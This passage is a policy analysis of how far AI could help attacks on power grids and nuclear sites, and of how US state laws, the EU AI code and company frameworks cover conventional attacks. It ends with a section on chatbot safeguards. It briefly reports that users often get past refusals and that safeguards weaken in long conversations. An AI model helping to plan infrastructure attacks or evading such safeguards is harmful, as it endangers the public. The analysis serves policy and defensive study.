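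Berlin had two large blackouts of this kind within four months. IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare* reports that on 3 January 2026 an attack by left-wing activists cut power to 45,000 households for five days. A suspected attack the previous September had left 50,000 households without power.

Such results are unusual. Utilities on the western North American grid reported 220 physical intrusions to the US Department of Energy in 2024, more than twice the 2023 figure. "Very few" of them cut off customers or otherwise affected the grid, according to *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025) by WECC, which oversees the grid's reliability. Nationally, the department counted 77% more incidents of deliberate damage to major power facilities in 2022 than in 2021.

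These counts do not give a success rate for causing blackouts, because many intruders only want to steal copper wire or break something. If serious attempts were a small share of the 220, their chance of success could be quite high, and under the 1/p ceiling AI could then add less. Blackouts caused by attackers do remain rare in these counts, even though reported incidents are rising quickly.

The attackers in Metcalf and Moore County did not need AI. The first attack came nine years before the release of ChatGPT and the second three days after it. The date of the Berlin attack does not show whether AI played any part there, but Moore County shows that a blackout of that size was possible without it. The intention to attack the grid was not new either. According to Claims Journal, a Department of Homeland Security report of January 2022 warned that domestic extremists had been developing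 "credible, specific plans" against electricity infrastructure since at least 2020.

Local attacks probably stay rare mainly because few people want to carry them out. Some who want to are incompetent or get caught, as Philippi did in Nashville. AI could add to this kind of harm by encouraging more people to try or by helping incompetent attackers succeed. It would be little help to skilled attackers like Karasev.

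### What a $100 billion attack would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that an AI-enabled cyberattack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record has caused.

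The largest well-documented grid cyberattack cut off 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in December 2015, according to the law firm Hunton's summary of a NERC report. To compare the scale of outages, the table shows the number of people affected multiplied by the days they went without power. The estimates assume two people per customer or household, and outages of six hours in Ukraine and four days in Moore County. They also assume everyone was cut off for the full period, so the figures for past attacks are probably too high.

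| Blackout | Who lost power | Duration | Person-days without power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, cyberattack, 2015 | 225,000 customers | Several hours | 0.1 million |
| Moore County, physical attack, 2022 | 45,000 customers | Days | 0.4 million |
| Berlin, physical attack, 2026 | 45,000 households | Five days | 0.5 million |
| GovAI's $100 billion scenario | 100 million people | About a week | 700 million |

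On these assumptions, the scenario is about 6,000 times as large as the Ukrainian blackout, close to GovAI's four orders of magnitude, and about 1,500 times as large as the Berlin blackout. The physical attacks affected far fewer customers than the cyberattack but caused more disruption, because the power stayed off for longer.

GovAI's figures imply about $143 of damage per person per day. At that rate, the Berlin blackout would have cost about $64 million. This estimate is rough because daily losses probably rise once food spoils and businesses run out of reserves. Estimates for very large blackouts also vary a lot. *Business Blackout*, a scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, puts the cost of 93 million Americans losing power at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version, according to Insurance Journal.

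GovAI examined two ways attackers could cause a $100 billion blackout. They could hack critical equipment to damage it physically, or they could set off a cascade, in which one failure leads to others across the grid, and then keep the power from coming back. The researchers found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either case. They concluded that attackers are limited by operational capacity, the ability to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

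Coordination differs from the bottlenecks in the earlier sections. A small attack needs each step to work only once, but a very large one needs the steps to work in many places at about the same time, and somebody has to manage the people and tools involved. Even for the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, which lasted only a few hours, the hackers began reconnaissance about six months beforehand.

### Why GovAI prefers a $10 billion threshold

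AI developers often set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to adding protections. GovAI thinks the $100 billion grid attack is a poor basis for a threshold that would trigger costly protections specific to that scenario. A model that could enable low-skilled attackers to organise something so difficult would probably already pose more serious risks in other domains, so the threshold would come too late to be of much use. AI's effect on the risk from the most capable states is unclear, because they may already be able to carry out such an attack and choose not to.

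GovAI thinks a $10 billion attack would be qualitatively easier, so AI might put one within an attacker's reach sooner. At GovAI's ratio of damage to disruption, it would mean about 70 million person-days without power, for example 10 million people for a week. That is still about 150 times the disruption in Berlin. GovAI says only that the lower figure "may" give more useful thresholds, and the full case for it would depend on the probabilities of attacks of each size.

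Kevin Mandia, who founded the cybersecurity firm Mandiant, also expects something smaller than a nationwide catastrophe. He told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that a major cyberattack would hit a few specific targets or one industry, because using up the best offensive tools on everything at once would make no sense. This is one expert's guess about attackers' motives, but it supports the same conclusion as GovAI's argument about their abilities.

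A hypothetical example illustrates why the middle of the range matters. If AI led to two extra attacks a year the size of the one in Berlin, at $64 million each, they would add $128 million a year to expected harm. A $10 billion attack would add the same amount if AI raised its yearly probability by 1.3 percentage points, and a $100 billion attack would need a rise of only 0.13 points. Experts might well disagree by more than that about either probability. The frequent small attacks are much easier to measure, but they do not necessarily account for most of the expected harm.

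### How much applies to physical attacks

GovAI studied cyberattacks, so its conclusions need checking before anyone applies them to physical attacks. Its estimate of scale should still apply, because a household without power suffers much the same losses whatever caused the blackout. The limit on coordination should also apply, and is probably tighter for physical attacks. They need a person or a machine at each target, while a network intruder can prepare attacks on many targets in advance from one room.

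Philippi's plot was exposed, and the risk of exposure also grows with the size of the group. If each participant independently had a 2% chance of giving the plot away, a group of four would have an 8% chance of exposure, and a group of 100 would have an 87% chance.

A leaked 2014 analysis, the main evidence on the other side, suggested that attackers could bring down large parts of the American grid by hitting far fewer sites than GovAI's dozens to hundreds, according to Utility Dive. If so, a physical attack might need less coordination than GovAI's work implies. But starting a widespread blackout is easier than keeping one going for a week, and GovAI counts sustaining the blackout as part of the task. When an accident blacked out most of Spain and Portugal in April 2025, operators restored nearly all the power by the following morning. To keep the power out for a week, attackers would have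 to do damage that operators could not work around.

Physical damage tends to last, which is an advantage for an attacker. The Ukrainian operators got the power back within hours by switching to manual control, though they worked under constraints for much longer. Moore County had to wait for repairs. A physical attacker might therefore need fewer successes than a hacker to cause the same disruption, which partly offsets the difficulty of reaching each site. The size of that offset depends on engineering details of the grid that nobody should publish.

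Solar panels, batteries and small generators are also spreading electricity production over many more places. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university laboratory that does research for the US government, argues that this multiplies the targets an adversary must disrupt to cause a blackout. The benefit is clearest against physical attackers, who would have to visit more places. Against hackers, it depends on how much the equipment has in common. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that seemingly independent organisations can share a risk if they rely on the same AI models, data or suppliers.

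### Nuclear sites

Nuclear sites are much better protected than most of the grid, and a successful attack on one could do much worse harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety, held workshops about nuclear sites in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. The nuclear security experts who took part were most worried about theft of material that could be used in a nuclear device and sabotage that would release a massive amount of radiation.

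Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) explains that operators protect nuclear sites with several independent layers of physical and computer security, an approach known as defence in depth. An intruder has to get past every layer, and the most sensitive material gets the strictest protection. Operators also try to detect intruders early and delay them so that guards have time to respond.

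The experts identified three ways in which AI might in theory erode this protection:

- It could gather scattered public information about a site and draw conclusions that nobody has published.
- It could help an attacker develop and refine a complex plan.
- It could produce convincing false messages to deceive staff or manipulate them.

The Forum calls this list preliminary. All three items are ways of using information, and none is specific to nuclear sites. The Forum therefore concludes that the "principal bottleneck" is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous nuclear knowledge. It suggests that testing and strengthening site protection may be a better focus than the abilities of AI models.

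That conclusion suits an organisation of AI developers, since it puts most of the work on others. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) reached a similar one in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper from the same workshops. They expect responsibility to fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community, partly because attackers can easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models. The Forum funded the workshops, so the paper is not fully independent support. But Case Lackner is a former security officer at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the main point, that a chatbot cannot supply nuclear material, does not depend on anyone's reputation.

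General knowledge of nuclear physics is clearly not the bottleneck, because it does not get anyone into a guarded building. Knowledge of how a particular building is guarded might help, and the Forum accepts that protection depends partly on keeping such information from attackers. Case Lackner and Kara note that regulators and courts have published so much technical detail about nuclear sites that few people could make sense of it without a machine. AI could remove some of the protection that this volume of material used to give.

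They expect AI to help attackers most with choosing a target and planning, and they think an attack on the highest-risk sites would still probably require physical access. Some of the experts also doubted how much was new, since earlier software could already sift large amounts of data. In GAO's tests, one plan overlooked the target's high walls, which is another reason for doubt because that target was much easier than a nuclear site.

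Even modest help could matter if it applied to every layer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site has five independent layers and an intruder has a 20% chance of getting past each. The chance of getting past all five is about 0.03%. If AI raised the chance at one layer to 30%, the overall chance would rise by half. If it did so at all five, the overall chance would rise to about 0.24%, nearly eight times the original figure. Defence in depth works best when no single tool helps against every layer, and a general-purpose assistant might help against all of them. Nobody has shown that current models help to this extent with guarded sites, and an intruder with a 0.24% chance would still almost certainly fail.

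The Forum also explains that outsiders may not find out soon because much of the information a good test would need, such as realistic threats and the weaknesses of real facilities, is sensitive or classified. AI developers therefore struggle to test for the risk, while nuclear operators may not know what the newest models can do. Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings between the two groups, which seems an inexpensive way to start.

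### Whether AI agents could supply the coordination

If coordination is what limits very large attacks, the important question is whether AI can coordinate them. A chatbot that only answers questions contributes little, but an agent can take a goal, divide it into tasks, carry out some of them and keep track of the rest, which is much closer to what GovAI means by operational capacity.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI programs could search tirelessly for vulnerabilities, adapt to defences and "coordinate assaults across multiple targets simultaneously". Thapa and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of research on AI and infrastructure, also expect adversaries to use frontier models to orchestrate multi-stage attacks faster. Both are forecasts about cyberattacks, and neither is backed by a measurement of how well agents coordinate an attack on the scale GovAI describes.

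The worry is reasonable for cyberattacks. Most of the coordination is done on a computer, and an attacker who lacks skilled staff could run many copies of one agent. AI progress may therefore ease GovAI's bottleneck fairly quickly, so anyone reassured by it should check it again with each generation of models.

In a physical attack, an AI agent could keep schedules, pass on messages and revise the plan when something went wrong, but it could not make the participants competent or loyal. The Boko Haram commander who consulted ChatGPT during a battle already had armed fighters who were used to taking his orders, so AI improved an existing organisation rather than creating one from strangers.

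AI might also help attackers recruit people. Case Lackner and Kara list AI-driven recruitment of insiders among the risks that nuclear operators should train for. An AI agent can approach many more people than a human recruiter could, but each approach adds a chance that somebody will tell the police, as in the calculation for the 100-person plot. The agent might lower that risk by choosing people more carefully, but there is no public evidence that it can.

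Machines that replace people would change the risk more. If one person could direct many autonomous machines, a large physical attack would start to resemble a cyberattack, with fewer accomplices who could betray it. The attacker would still have to obtain the machines and whatever they carried, which would get harder as the attack grew, even though finding enough people would be less of an obstacle. This is one reason to follow robotics as well as chatbots when judging physical risks.

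Researchers could safely test whether AI helps people coordinate. They could ask groups of strangers to complete a harmless job that needs people in a dozen places at once, and have an AI agent organise half of the groups. They would learn more about the bottleneck GovAI identified this way than by testing again whether a chatbot can write a plan.

### States and the fear of retaliation

States already have the organisation that other attackers lack. Michael Ball, who heads the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that nation states can disrupt critical infrastructure on the continent. But he also said that no cyberattack had yet cut off any electricity customers there, and that physical attacks had done so only locally (Ball, 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*).

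GovAI's explanation is that states hold back outside active conflict because they fear retaliation or escalation. Murray and colleagues assume the same in their two infrastructure cases. In the larger one, a state wants to be able to inflict billions of dollars of losses on the United States without triggering "unequivocal retaliation". That is nearer to GovAI's $10 billion level than to its $100 billion one, which suggests that the lower threshold is also the more relevant one for states. But Murray and colleagues assumed this limit rather than observing it. Good defences, or a preference for spying over sabotage, could also explain part of the record.

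If states hold back out of fear, AI help with planning or coordination changes little, because they attempt almost no attacks, and those they did attempt would already be likely to succeed. AI could lead to more attempts by weakening that fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, and a government that expects to escape blame has less reason to hold back. This effect is weaker for physical attacks, because investigators have equipment to examine and sometimes people to arrest.

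War removes much of the restraint. By 2026 Russian strikes had brought Ukraine's power grid close to collapse, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. This is the closest recent example of physical damage on the scale GovAI considered, and it took a national military several years. President Trump threatened Iran's electricity grid the same year, and Iran said it would retaliate against energy and water systems across the Gulf. The war with Iran has also affected countries not fighting in it. Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an essay from August 2026, describes how Iranian hackers shut down a minor British power plant for several days, causing little damage.

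*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that non-state groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable and less afraid of retaliation. A government can threaten another country's territory and economy, but a scattered group may offer no obvious target. The most dangerous attacker would therefore combine a state's ability to organise with a terrorist group's indifference to the consequences. Few groups have come close to this. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, and Boko Haram has territory and a chain of command, but neither has caused a large blackout in another country. If AI agents made it easy to organise like a state, the number of such attackers could rise from almost none, and the record of past attacks would give little warning.

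## Which laws and company rules cover physical attacks

Several laws already place duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, but those duties may not cover attacks on infrastructure. Suppose someone asks a popular chatbot to help plan an attack on an electricity substation, carries it out with ordinary materials and cuts off power to 45,000 homes for several days. The attack is conventional, meaning it involves no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The attacker has clearly committed serious crimes, but it is much less clear whether the company behind the chatbot had a legal duty to test for this danger, guard against it or report it.

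### How a rule on models works

Most model rules, including the ones companies write for themselves, go through the same steps:

1. Lawmakers or the company list the harms they want to prevent.
2. They set a capability threshold for each harm.
3. The developer tests each new model against the threshold.
4. If the model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back.
5. The developer reports its test results and any serious incidents.
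6. An authority investigates and penalises developers who break the rule.

Each step depends on the list of harms. If conventional attacks are not on it, the developer doesn't have to set a threshold for them, and so doesn't have to test for them, guard against them or report on them.

Three laws matter most here. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to comply with the EU law.

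AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The New York State Senate publishes the text of *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy of the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Step | California | New York | EU law and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Presumed covered above 10^25 operations |
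| Harms | Fixed list | Same list | Four fixed risks, plus others the developer identifies |
| Capability thresholds | Developer sets them | Same | Developer sets them, including one its model has not reached |
| Tests | Developer chooses and publishes a summary | Same | Detailed standards, usually with outside evaluators |
| Safeguards | Whatever the developer's own framework requires | Same | Enough to make the risk acceptable before release |
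| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In both states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. The "operations" are the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

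### California's vetoed bill

California came close to passing a law with room for conventional attacks. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers take reasonable care to avoid models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon;
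- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave "precise instructions" for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that would be a crime for a human;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

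The infrastructure clause covered only cyberattacks. The oversight clause included aiding and abetting a crime, which sounds like a chatbot helping someone plan an attack. But that clause required the model to act with limited human supervision, which would be hard to argue in the test case because the attacker is directing the chatbot.

The last clause is the best fit. It named no weapon, so there is a good argument that it would have covered a conventional attack that did $500 million of damage. At the ratio of damage to disruption in GovAI's study of grid attacks, that much damage corresponds to about 500,000 people without power for a week, roughly eight times the disruption in Berlin in January 2026. The test case is far smaller, but it could still have mattered because the bill applied to risks a developer should foresee, and a model that helps with a small attack may also be able to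 help with a large one.

The drawback of open-ended clauses like this is that a developer cannot easily test for every grave harm that a court might later call comparable, as it can for help with a known type of weapon. Without such a clause, though, the law may treat two equally destructive attacks differently because of the tools the attackers used. I think the clause was defensible with a $500 million threshold, since few conventional attacks could plausibly reach it, but it would have been much harder to apply with a low one.

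The bill was also meant to account for what attackers could do without the model. An early draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without it. This test is close to a legal definition of uplift. The final version instead excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources.

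Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

### California's current law

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a less strict successor. It concerns "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

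- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The test case meets none of these conditions, because the weapon is conventional, a person directs the attack, and the model does what its user asks. The definition would exclude the attack even if it cut power to half the country.

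The damage is also too small to meet the billion-dollar threshold. Even the 2013 Metcalf attack caused only about 1.5% of that amount. By GovAI's ratio, about a million people would have to lose power for a week to cause a billion dollars of economic harm. The outage would probably have to be even larger to meet the legal threshold, because the law counts damage to or loss of property, and much of the cost of a blackout is lost business.

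The legal answer depends as much on who is in charge as on the weapon, so small changes to the case can change it. The table assumes the harm is large enough to be covered.

| Variation | Within California's definition? |
| --- | --- |
| A person uses a chatbot to plan a conventional attack | No |
| A person uses a chatbot to help with a cyberattack on the grid | Probably not, because a person is in charge |
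| An AI agent hacks the grid with no meaningful supervision | Yes |
| An unsupervised AI agent directs drones that wreck substations but injure nobody | Probably not, because destroying property is not one of the listed crimes |
| A chatbot gives expert help with a radiological weapon | Yes |

The second row is surprising, since the legislature named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among its reasons for the law. California's gap therefore extends beyond physical attacks to most cases in which a person uses AI as an assistant, unless the person wants a CBRN weapon.

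A physical attack on a nuclear site is harder to classify. Sabotage with ordinary explosives could release radiation, but the law refers to creating or releasing a "weapon", and a damaged reactor may not count as one. The EU code is clearer here because it covers CBRN "attacks or accidents".

SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. GAO's investigators said the details they obtained were not novel, so the exclusion would cover much of their material. A plan that a chatbot assembled from a hundred scattered pages might fall outside it, because no public source has the plan in that form. SB 1047 would probably have treated such a plan more leniently, since an ordinary person could have found each page.

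Both of GAO's scenarios involved conventional attacks. California's SB 53 was already in effect when GAO ran its tests, but a chatbot supplying those plans would not by itself have met the law's definition of a catastrophic risk for any of the four companies.

A developer whose model posed a listed risk would still have fairly light duties. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, summarise their risk assessments and report critical incidents, but lets them choose the thresholds and safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

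The duty to report incidents has one odd exception to the limits on weapons. Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it results in death or injury. If the substation attack hurt someone, the developer would have to report it if the attackers had planned it with a stolen copy of a frontier model, but not if they had used an open-weight model that they had lawfully downloaded.

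The list of harms is unlikely to grow by itself. Starting in 2027, a state department will recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York's copy of the California definition

The New York legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version was stricter because it barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* puts the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

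The original bill also addressed harm that another person inflicts using a model. According to the New York State Assembly's text, such harm would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it. These conditions would suit the case of the substation attacker, but they applied only to harm from CBRN weapons or a model's autonomous conduct, so the bill would have excluded a conventional attack before they were considered.

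Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act replaced the term "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy think tank, describes the two definitions as identical in its *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The test case therefore falls outside New York's law for the same reasons.

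New York has a better way to notice the gap, however. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write detailed rules and, from 2028, will publish a yearly report that may recommend changes to the act. If AI-assisted conventional attacks became common, the office could recommend that the act cover them.

### The European Union's broader category

The EU law starts from the much wider idea of "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, lists "major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences to public health and safety" among these risks and doesn't limit them to particular weapons.

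The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also list other possible risks, analyse them and decide which are systemic. The examples they have to draw on for this list include risks to "critical sectors or infrastructure".

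So the developer in the test case should at least consider conventional attacks. Whether it must do more depends on three characteristics that the code treats as essential to a systemic risk.

**The risk must come from abilities that only the most advanced models have.** This is the hardest condition to meet. The attackers in Moore County caused a blackout of the same size without a chatbot, and weaker models can probably give much of the same planning help. A model that could coordinate attacks on dozens of sites would be more likely to meet this condition, since older models could not do that.

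**It must have a significant impact on the EU market.** A week-long regional blackout probably does, but a blackout that affects 45,000 of the EU's roughly 200 million households probably doesn't.

**Its impact must be able to spread at scale through the products and companies that use the model.** A popular model gives similar help to every user, which may meet this condition, though the drafters perhaps meant other kinds of spread.

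I suspect a developer could reasonably decide today that help with a single substation attack is not a systemic risk, but that this decision would get harder to defend as AI agents improve. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues more generally in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty.

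The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission to clarify that these duties apply only to risks specific to frontier AI. That would give companies more certainty but also make it easier to exclude conventional attacks.

If a developer classified conventional attacks as a systemic risk, it would face much stricter requirements than in California. It would have to test the model with methods at least as good as those realistic attackers would use, check that its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them, and withhold the model if the remaining risk was unacceptable. Such an assessment might resemble GAO's covert tests.

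The EU rules on incidents are easier to apply to the test case because they depend on what happened, regardless of the weapon. A signatory has two days to report if its model directly or indirectly led to "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". A power cut lasting several days may not count as irreversible. But the developer would have ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to property, which would probably include wrecked transformers. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the deadlines depend largely on what the police find and disclose.

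A company that signs the code must review police and media reports for such incidents. It must also consider near misses when it assesses risks, although the reporting deadlines apply only to harm that has occurred.

Most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means. The Commission can now request access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines or have a model withdrawn. For a company with €10 billion of turnover, the largest fine would be €300 million. The Commission says it will usually start with technical discussions.

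Neither the state laws nor the EU code clearly requires a company to warn the police when it finds a user planning a conventional attack. The 24-hour rules in California and New York apply only after a "critical safety incident" as those laws define it, and the EU's deadlines begin after the damage has occurred.

### Washington's focus on cyber capabilities

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals almost entirely with computer security. It told agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners.

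A model's ability to help with a physical attack plays no part in that decision. It might still come up indirectly, because a model that is very good at hacking is likely to be good at planning too, and agencies with early access could in principle test both abilities. The order does not require this or set a standard for it. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders would struggle to find out whether any agency had tried.

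By its own terms, the order also cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Its section on criminals directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. That section does not prioritise cases against people who use AI to plan bombings, although attacking an energy facility is already a federal crime.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute, giving it access to major new models before and after release. When the department renamed the institute in June 2025, it told staff to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These instructions don't rule out work on conventional attacks, but such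 attacks don't appear to be a priority.

Congress has come closest to addressing AI-assisted physical attacks with Representative August Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist organisations use generative AI. The House passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025 and sent it to the Senate's homeland security committee, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). Three Republican senators introduced a bill for similar assessments in June 2026, and it went to the same committee, according to LegiScan's *US SB4762* (2026).

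These bills would help fill the gap in official estimates but would place no duties on AI developers. Quiver Quantitative's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*, a summary of the House bill, says the assessments would include the development of dangerous weapons. But the examples in Pfluger's announcement, reproduced in Capitol Releases' *Rep. Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act Advanced by House Committee*, are groups like Islamic State and al-Qaeda. An assessment limited to organisations might miss the lone attacker in the test case.

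Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. In the new Congress, Senator Hassan's promised hearing will cover AI risks to critical infrastructure as well as homeland security. She said Congress "must quickly take up and pass legislation", MeriTalk reported. She has demanded stronger safeguards before release and reports of illegal activity to the police. Both requirements would apply to the test case unless the drafters borrowed California's definition of catastrophic risk. A law with that definition would not cover the GAO tests that prompted the hearing.

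### What the companies' own rules cover

SB 53 and the EU code leave developers to set their own thresholds, so the companies' documents matter a great deal. Each of the four companies in GAO's tests has a safety framework, which defines the abilities that trigger extra testing and protection before a model's release, and a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do. Companies revise these documents often. The comparison below uses 2025 versions, except for Google's usage policy, which dates from December 2024.

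| Company | Main dangers in the safety framework | Closest wording in the usage policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | Bans attacks on critical infrastructure, and the making of weapons and explosives |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Bans terrorism, conventional weapons and the destruction of property |
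| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models | Google bans help with violent extremism, terrorism and illegal activity |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; loss of control | Bans serious harm to human life and the development of weapons of mass destruction |

Anthropic's usage policy is the most explicit about infrastructure, and its examples include power grids and water treatment. OpenAI's is the most explicit about conventional weapons. Google's mentions harm to infrastructure, but in a passage about spam, malware and computer services.

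The substation attacker would break at least the first three companies' usage policies, and probably xAI's too if the attack endangered lives. But none of the frameworks lists conventional attacks on infrastructure among its main dangers. xAI's comes closest because it mentions critical infrastructure and harm above 100 deaths or $1 billion, but it focuses on weapons of mass destruction and "cyberterrorist" attacks.

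OpenAI has explained its choice in the most detail. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks a danger only if, among other conditions, the harm would be both severe and "net new". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Harm is net new if the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.

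The test case meets neither of OpenAI's conditions, because the damage threshold is thousands of times the estimated cost of the Berlin blackout and the Moore County attackers carried out their attack without a chatbot. The "net new" condition is a reasonable way to build a baseline into a company rule, but it could also exclude the added danger from more people attempting a familiar kind of attack. Whether that danger counts as new depends on how strictly OpenAI interprets "at that scale".

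The severity condition makes sense for deciding which dangers justify the strictest protections, but it is harder to defend as a general rule. A company could handle lesser dangers with ordinary refusals and account bans, as all four already do to some degree, but there may be no outside check on those measures before release. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models refused far more often on explosives than on some kinds of planning, which fits this pattern.

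SB 53 requires developers to publish any general restrictions on how people may use a model, but it doesn't penalise a company for failing to enforce its usage policy. It does penalise large developers that fail to follow their own safety frameworks. A company that moved its rules on conventional attacks from its usage policy into its framework might therefore expose itself to fines of up to $1 million, though its lawyers could argue that the law's frameworks concern only catastrophic risk.

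Lawmakers could close much of the gap by requiring large developers to test how well they enforce their usage policies and to publish the results. That would cover the substation attacker without a new list of harms, and it would cost less than treating every conventional attack as a potential catastrophe. Companies might respond by writing vaguer policies, so the law would probably need to require every policy to cover a few subjects, such as explosives and attacks on infrastructure.

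## What safeguards on AI models stop and what they miss

Most rules on AI models depend on safeguards, some of which act before the user reads an answer and others weeks later. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the sequence of safeguards for ChatGPT. Someone planning an attack on a substation could in principle trigger any of them.

### From a refusal to a police referral

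OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The model may still discuss violence for factual, historical or preventive reasons, but it should leave out operational detail. Determined users have often got past refusals, so companies add safeguards outside the model.

The first safeguard is automatic filtering. Classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, scan users' messages and behavior. Other tools search for listed words or match files against known harmful material. Filters are fast and treat every user alike, but they can't determine why someone wrote a message.

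Detection over many messages is meant to make up for that. A question that looks harmless on its own can look alarming after 30 others. This matters a great deal for infrastructure, because someone planning to attack a substation may ask largely the same questions an engineer could ask. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could degrade in long ones, according to Mint's *Think twice before typing!* The company said in April 2026 that it had made ChatGPT better at recognising warning signs in long conversations, but it gave no figures.

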